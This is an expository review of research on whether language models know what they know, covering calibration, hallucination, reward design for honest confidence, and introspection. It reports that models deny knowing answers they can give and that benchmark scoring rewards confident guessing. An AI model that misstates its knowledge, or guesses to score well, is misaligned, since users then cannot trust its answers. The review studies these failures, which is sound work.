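If the judgement rests on cues, a model could learn new facts without getting better at judging what it knows. Fu and colleagues first used causal tracing to find where in the network the judgement forms. They ran the model on a question and recorded its activations. Then they ran it again with the subject's name corrupted, which disturbed the yes-or-no judgement, and restored the original activations one layer at a time. The layers where restoring the activations most repaired the judgement presumably carry the information it depends on.

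In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at layers 20 and 21 of 28 with all six prompt wordings. In models of the same family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, it also peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier tracing work had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through, which suggests that the model first recalls and then judges. This is fairly weak evidence, because the figure for recall comes from experiments on other models, and the model would have to form a "yes" or "no" reply near the output in any case.

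The team then trained seven models on trivia questions with the correct answers and tested them on different questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of their self-assessment fell in six. The fall was large only in Qwen2.5-3B, which went from 0.739 to 0.519, where 0.5 is the level of guessing. The scores of the other five fell by 0.016 to 0.042, and two of those had started so close to 0.5 that they had little room to fall.

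Since the test questions were new, memorised answers can't explain the gain in accuracy. In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues tried to insert 200 specific facts by directly editing a model's parameters. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

To fix this, the team labelled each question according to whether the updated model could answer it, then trained the model to predict the label. In all seven models, this raised the AUROC above its original level and kept most or all of the gain in accuracy. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the team's error rates converted to numbers of questions.

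| Qwen2.5-7B, per 100 questions | Right answers | Right but denied | Wrong but claimed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53 | 11 | 24 | 0.72 |
| After training on answers | 60 | 23 | 14 | 0.68 |
| After training the judgement too | 60 | 5 | 23 | 0.82 |

Training on answers more than doubled this model's underclaiming, as expected if its self-assessment still reflected what it knew before training. But the same kind of training made Qwen2.5-32B overclaim more. It claimed to know the answers to 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%.

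Training the judgement also improved the ranking of questions more than the cut-off between "yes" and "no". After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made nearly as many false claims as before. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know rose from 50% to 79%, although its AUROC improved. The method failed with two older Llama 2 models, which learned to answer more questions but still had an AUROC of 0.5.

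The repair also doesn't last as a model learns new facts. In another experiment, the team taught a model three batches of facts, one after another. When they trained its self-assessment only after the first batch, it marked as known 46% of the questions the model got wrong at that point, and 75% after the third batch. When they retrained it after every batch, the figure fell to 20%.

### Knowing more than it claims

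Some of the clearest evidence of underclaiming comes from finance. Analysts often test whether a model can forecast share prices by trying it on past months, but this doesn't measure forecasting if the model remembers what happened. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether analysts can rely on a model's own account of what it remembers. Its test, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering share prices, economic statistics and the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

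In one prompt, the model picks the right value for a share price or a statistic from four options. Another prompt has eight options, with each value listed once with "I know this value" and once as a guess with "I do not know this value". To measure accuracy, the team used only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. They also scored the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would give no advantage. Guessing then gives an accuracy of about 27%.

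| Model | Accuracy (%) | Claims to know (%) | Accuracy when it claims (%) | Accuracy when it denies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |

GPT-5 answered 76% of 1,340 facts correctly, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set of 2,226. Qian and colleagues' results imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340, which is still far below 76%. It also correctly answered 61% of the facts it denied knowing.

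The 61% includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 knew a share $k$ of the facts it denied knowing and guessed the rest, then $k + 0.27(1-k) = 0.61$, so $k$ is about 0.47. Some of that 47% may be partial knowledge. A model that remembers roughly where Intel's share price stood in January 2021 can rule out some of the options without knowing that it closed at 55.51 dollars. Hart's participants were also able to recognise answers they could not recall, and they were not wrong to answer "I don't know". Part of the gap may therefore reflect a strict standard for "know", although GPT-5 could see the four options when it denied knowing the answer, so it only had to recognise the right one.

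The denials also depended heavily on the kind of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, all the larger models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. GPT-5 seems to disclaim knowledge of share prices as a class, perhaps because people rarely remember exact prices.

The dates of the facts also mattered. GPT-5 claimed to know none of the facts from after September 2024, when its knowledge does end, and this accounts for part of the difference between 95% and 61%. Among facts from the same period, the difference was only 18 percentage points. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, closer to the December 2023 training cutoff that its developer, Meta, gives. Its claims may depend more on what it has learned about its cutoff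 than on which facts it can recall.

### Predicting success at tasks

A model that works on longer tasks needs to judge whether it can finish a task before starting it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception and showed signs of improvement from one model to the next.

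The team then offered the models programming tasks as a series of nine contracts. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the tasks were chosen so that it would succeed at half of them. As with the scoring of AA-Omniscience, accepting a contract pays on average only when the chance of success is above 0.5. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

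Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising which tasks to turn down. GPT-4.1 changed very little, even though the conversation included its earlier failures.

Getting further into a task didn't reliably help either. On 500 longer software tasks, the models gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only four of the ten models tested predicted the outcome significantly better after finishing than at the start.

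Newer models, by contrast, seem to underestimate their general ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, gave a similar estimate to Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model.

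Variengien also let the models search the web and run code to test themselves, but this barely changed their estimates. When the estimates did change, it was mostly because the models had worked out where their training data ended and concluded that they must be a more recent model. Variengien suspects that models judge their own abilities by the older models described in the training text, and that solving very hard tasks during post-training doesn't change this judgment. The experiment was quick and didn't test this explanation directly. The explanation would account for the low scores, but not for the overconfidence about programming tasks a year earlier, when the models could see the actual task.

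### Do overclaiming and underclaiming share a cause?

All models may be able to tell reasonably well which questions are hard for them, and differ only in how sure they have to be before they claim they can answer. A model with a low threshold would then overclaim, and one with a high threshold would underclaim.

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, offers some support. In a game for 17 models, each model either answered a question itself or delegated it to a simulated teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. The models tended to delegate the questions on which their own answer probabilities were more spread out, even after Ackerman allowed for visible signs of difficulty. The correlation reached about 0.5 at most, and the models relied heavily on those visible signs as well. (Whether such a signal amounts to introspection is a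 separate dispute, in which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set stricter conditions.)

A longer report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, separates a model's threshold for delegating from how well its choices match what it knows. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. A model that delegates too often may still choose the right questions to delegate first, and Grok 3 was among the models whose choices best matched what they knew. A shift in threshold would also explain how Claude Sonnet 3.5 made more money without getting better at telling what it knew from what it didn't.

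But a threshold can't explain why one model makes both mistakes on different subjects. In FinDendro, Llama 3.3 knew considerably more share prices than it claimed to, but it claimed to know 53% of the economic statistics and got only 32% right. Raising its threshold would reduce the false claims about statistics but make the underclaiming of share prices worse. Misleading cues, which only partly match what the model knows, would fit both mistakes better. If exact share prices seem unknowable and inflation rates seem familiar, a judgement based on those impressions will be too low for share prices and too high for inflation rates.

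Underclaiming may also have a separate cause, because developers train models to decline questions when they might make up an answer, as Google did with Gemma 2. GPT-5 may have learned to deny knowing exact prices, regardless of what its activations contain. FinDendro records only the options a model chooses, so it can't show whether the model has a poor internal signal of what it knows or a good one that its replies don't reflect. A probe might show this in an open model such as Llama 3.3, if it could separate the facts the model denies knowing but gets right from those it denies knowing and gets wrong.

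The right correction therefore differs from model to model. GPT-5 would do quite well with the crude rule of claiming to know every fact dated up to September 2024. Based on Qian and colleagues' data, it would claim nearly twice as many facts as it does now, and about 86% of its claims would be right, down from 95%. If Llama 3.3 applied the same rule with its official cutoff, it would claim to know two and a half years of figures on which it does no better than guessing.

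## Why models guess, and whether training can make them admit ignorance

When a language model doesn't know a fact, it often guesses. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Plausible falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

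### Writing valid text is harder than recognising it

The argument starts by turning the model into a judge. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. A base model gives each statement a probability. Now set it a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, then

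$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The model's rate of writing errors is at least twice its rate of misjudging statements, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that consists of statements it accepts and the share of the training source's text that consists of those same statements.

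In the proof, a model can misjudge a statement by accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If a calibrated model rejects a lot of valid text, it must also produce a lot of text whose probability is below the threshold. Valid statements can't account for much of that text, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest has to be errors.

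A birthday missing from the training text illustrates the bound. There are 365 possible statements, 364 of them wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about every error but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test. Here $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

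A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be very large because that sentence is rare in the training text. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero because any gap leaves an easy way to reduce the loss, which is much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibration. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. For example, a database of questions and answers that returned "I don't know" for any question it didn't contain would never hallucinate.

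(The *Nature* version adds that finished assistants should be poorly calibrated. This refers to $\delta$, which concerns how often a model writes each kind of text. An assistant that says "I don't know" where the training text would have a date has a large $\delta$, but the confidence it states can still match its accuracy.)

The most serious objection is to how the argument separates valid statements from errors. *Innovation* (2026) examines the argument's predecessor, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, and finds that it has no notion of truth. It counts anything the source of the documents can produce as a fact. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it is a correct new inference.

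The 2025 version partly avoids this objection, because its valid statements can include truths that the training source lacks. The objection hardly matters for birthdays, since each person has only one. It matters more for open-ended writing, where many statements may be true. This makes the ratio $|V|/|E|$ larger and the bound weaker.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

The bound is only informative when the model misjudges many statements, and how often it does so depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model has to guess any birthday that wasn't in its training data.

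Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will lack from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. This doesn't mean that a model can't remember something it has read once. The idea is Alan Turing's, and it concerns the facts the model has never read. Imagine a training text with 100 mentions of birthdays, 20 of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. When a fifth of the sample consists of people who turned up once, about a fifth of further mentions from the same source will concern people who haven't turned up yet. If $s$ is the share of facts seen once and $N$ the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

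$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is not always negligible, though. With a million examples and a $\delta$ of 0, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, and it takes a hundred million to bring it to 18%. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as the facts do in the training text. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that will see more errors.

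Some hallucinations have a different cause. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters does follow a rule, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D, though reasoning would not have produced Kalai's birthday.

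### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training can teach a model to abstain instead of inventing an answer, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues think the main benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns zero.

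Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is 0 when $p = t$ and positive only when $p$ is higher. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) Answering with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and with an 80% chance it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

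| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

How a test is graded can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got about 75% of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 26% wrong (InfoQ, 2025). If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score roughly −0.5 per question and GPT-5-mini close to 0.

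AA-Omniscience already penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question also state its penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more at higher penalties, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues report that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the stated penalty made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right.

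The same experiment tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer interested in the leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every level. (At a penalty of zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison tests something slightly different.)

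InfoQ also quotes a critic who objects to the remedy itself. GPT-5-mini has a low error rate, but it answers "I don't know" to more than half the questions, and the critic says "Nobody would use something that did that". SimpleQA's questions cover details such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. Still, the objection points to a gap in the case against right-or-wrong grading. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. If users also prefer confident answers, as the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give some reason to fear, changing the leaderboards will remove only part of the incentive.

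Better models won't make the problem disappear either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that some questions have no answer that a model could find, however capable it is and however good its search tools are.

### Rewarding an honest probability

A penalty for wrong answers only makes the model decide whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. Developers can get more information by having the model state that chance as a probability and rewarding it for the accuracy of its estimate. They have to choose the reward carefully, because some natural choices encourage the model to exaggerate.

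Take a model with a 60% chance of being right, and charge it the plain distance between its stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it states 0.6, it loses 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average. If it states 1, it loses only 0.40, so claiming certainty is the better policy. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes this advantage. With true probability $p$ and stated confidence $q$, the average loss is

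$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term by misreporting, and the second is smallest when $q = p$. The expected penalty is now 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic loss used in pre-training is another.

A proper rule on its own still leaves a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays

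$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average works out at $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. An honest model therefore earns $p^2$, which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, while the deliberate mistake earns 0. The best policy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability.

This doesn't work with every proper rule. With the logarithmic loss instead of the squared one, an honest 60% answer would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake would again score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works if the rule is bounded, meaning that the penalty for any single mistake is limited, and the reward for a right answer is large enough in comparison.

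### What the training achieves, and what it costs

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, the model answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, but the team had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. In another, it solved mathematics problems. The team compared RLCR with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and also tested the resulting models on other question sets.

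| Training task and reward | Accuracy, same task (%) | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after warm-up | 72.2 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

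The model trained on HotpotQA with the usual reward had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time (1 − 0.63 accuracy), and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about one point. Some of this improvement may be easier to achieve than it looks, since a model can often detect that a paragraph is missing.

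On other tasks the improvement was smaller, and an error of 0.21 is still high. The model also gave conflicting answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1. The most serious drawback came from a warm-up in which the model was first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration of the mathematics versions but cut accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, below the 47.8% of the untrained base model. RLCR's replies on HotpotQA were also almost three times as long as usual, because the model wrote about its uncertainty before giving a number. Leaving this out brought the length nearly back to normal, with a calibration error of 0.09.

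*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to state the confidence it has, measured by how much its repeated answers agree. The method, RLMF, takes its name from metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The model states a confidence for every sentence, and the main part of the reward depends on how close these numbers are to the agreement among samples. The model then predicts how close they are. When its numbers were better than average, an accurate prediction makes the training signal up to twice as strong. Smaller parts of the reward go to right answers and to calibration against the truth.

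RLMF improved the match between stated confidence and agreement, where 1 is a perfect score, from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, averaged over ten question sets. The same training without the extra feedback resulted in scores of 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help.

A close match of this kind doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score that compares the agreement among samples with the facts. The extra feedback improved this score from 0.26 to 0.19 in Qwen3-8B but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 in Llama, which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 57% with the 2,000 questions that Liu and colleagues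 selected using the model's own ratings, but fell to 23% with 2,000 random ones.

Training a model to abstain can also make it refuse questions it could have answered. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered questions using retrieved documents. They took questions to which the model had replied "I don't know" and sampled more answers from it. For many questions, most of these answers were wrong, but for some, more than half were right, and for a few, nearly all were.

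Their training method therefore varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. It samples several replies to each question and uses those that contain an answer to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. If five of six attempted answers are wrong, the probability is about 0.94 and "I don't know" earns +0.44. If five of six are right, the probability is about 0.06 and "I don't know" earns −0.44. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, with a Brier-type penalty for misplaced confidence subtracted in both cases. Across two models and three question sets, the method reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% and produced more reliable answers than competing methods.

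Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a model to judge whether it knew the answer to a question without seeing the answer it gave. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answers. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 0 for a wrong answer with "yes", and 1 for any answer with "no", so it gained no advantage by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The researchers then moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

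Training improved discrimination in all five models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). The improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts the model had learned beforehand. But needless denials remained common. After training, Qwen2.5-7B could still correctly answer 36% of the questions it denied knowing the answers to, down from 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied knowing the answers to 18% of the trivia questions but got 82% of those right.

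### Learning to track consistency instead of truth

All these methods improve a model's confidence estimates on average, but the average can hide which mistakes the model now recognises. To examine this, Yax and colleagues trained their ten open models to predict, before answering, how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They held out whole topics for testing, so a model might train on other branches of medicine and then be tested on ophthalmology.

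Before training, the models' numerical estimates of their own accuracy had almost no correlation with their real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from the change in measurement, because the second figure uses a probe on the model's activations instead of a number the model writes.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the probe had learned. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option, and consistency as how strongly its probability concentrates on any one option:

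$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was too high on many of the questions where it reliably picked a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy often did. On arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

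The arithmetic topics were all closely related, so the test questions resembled the training questions much more than in medicine or science. To check whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every subject. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less similar a question's meaning was to the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

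Tracking consistency also appeared early in training, while tracking accuracy came later. When the team placed the probe halfway through the network, they still found tracking of consistency but little tracking of accuracy. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model do well at subtraction and badly at division. What the observer saw would help predict how the model does on more subtraction and division, but would help little in predicting how it does on ophthalmology questions.

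This suggests that the training teaches a model to detect when its answers are inconsistent, and that it will miss many of the errors it makes consistently. Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from a model's internals, because a firmly learned falsehood can look just like a truth there. They tested fairly small models on multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might do better. The wide improvement that Park and colleagues found doesn't settle whether training can help a model detect these errors, since a model could achieve that improvement by tracking consistency alone.

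Penalties for guessing have the same limit. If someone's birthday wasn't in the training text, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, and a suitable reward can teach it to act on that sign of doubt. But if the training text taught the model a falsehood, it may put its chance of being right at 95%. It will then answer even when an error loses nine points, because answering is the correct choice given that estimate. To catch the mistake, someone has to check the answer against a source outside the model. Training with answer keys does this for the questions it covers, and on Yax and colleagues' evidence the benefit extends mainly to very similar questions.

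## Introspection: do models have access to their own internal states?

If a model's confidence tracks how consistently it answers a question, that confidence is information about the model, not about the subject of the question. The model may get this information from its own activations or from the wording of the question. In the second case, anyone who had watched the model answer similar questions could make the same estimate.

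Introspection is a report about an internal state that depends on that state and not on guesswork from visible text. A model that can introspect has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get from the same inputs and outputs.

People seem to introspect without effort, but philosophers and psychologists still argue about it, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Some tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion. The classic evidence for doubting introspection comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Yet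 nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

A confabulation is a sincere-sounding reason that a person makes up after the fact. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they would apply to a stranger's. Someone who believes that good stockings have a fine weave will mention the weave when explaining why they chose a pair. The explanation may be correct if the theory happens to fit, but the person did not find it by looking inward. Language models are trained on text that contains many such theories, so they are well equipped to explain their own behaviour in the same way.

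### What would count as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** it causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
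- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered a fact about its state internally, instead of merely turning the state into words.

A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct. But it learned the phrase in training and would write it whatever its activations contained, so the description isn't grounded in its internal state. The facts models learn about themselves this way are also limited. Variengien asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They could identify their family, such as Claude, but not their version or tier within it.

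A model can also infer its state from its own words. If researchers alter a model so that it keeps writing about love, it may remark on this after a few sentences. The remark depends on the altered state, but anyone reading the same sentences could have made it, so it fails the test of internality.

The fourth condition covers a subtler case. Researchers push the model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and then writes "love" because that is now the most probable word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not register its own state before writing the word.

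Other definitions are looser or stricter. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They still don't count a model's account of how it produced a piece of "creative" writing as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too easy to meet. They had models reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. A model might infer that its temperature is high because its text has become erratic, but any reader might infer the same thing. Song and colleagues therefore require the model to use a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

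Singh and colleagues accept privileged access as a necessary condition but argue that it isn't sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, in which one of the network's states represents something about another, such as that an answer was a guess. This is close to Lindsey's fourth condition.

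It is very hard to demonstrate that a model represents its own internal states. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold. The rule might catch every alteration without representing anything about itself. Its reports would then be as accurate as those of a system that does represent its own states, so we can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone. Lindsey concedes this and claims only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

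### Predicting and reporting one's own behaviour

Several teams tested models' self-knowledge before researchers began altering activations to do so. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024; summarised in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*) trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of a reply. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it predict the same properties of the first model's answers. The first model made better predictions than the second, which suggests that it had information about itself that was not in those records. When the team changed the first model's behaviour through further training that contained no predictions, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old.

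The ability was narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as a story, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. A model can also predict the second character of its answer simply by working out the answer silently and reading off the character. Singh and colleagues point out that this simulation relies on privileged access, because the other model can't run the same computation, but it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states.

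*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested for privileged access using grammar. A model that has learned English grammar should assign a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table". Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If it consulted its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. Song, Hu and Mahowald found that they did not. They suspect that Binder and colleagues' result also comes from similarity rather than privileged access, since similar models predict each other well and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey holds that models do have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but that none of these results shows awareness of their own processing.

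Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to value natural light twice as much as quiet. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from existing text. When asked for the weights, they reported them accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

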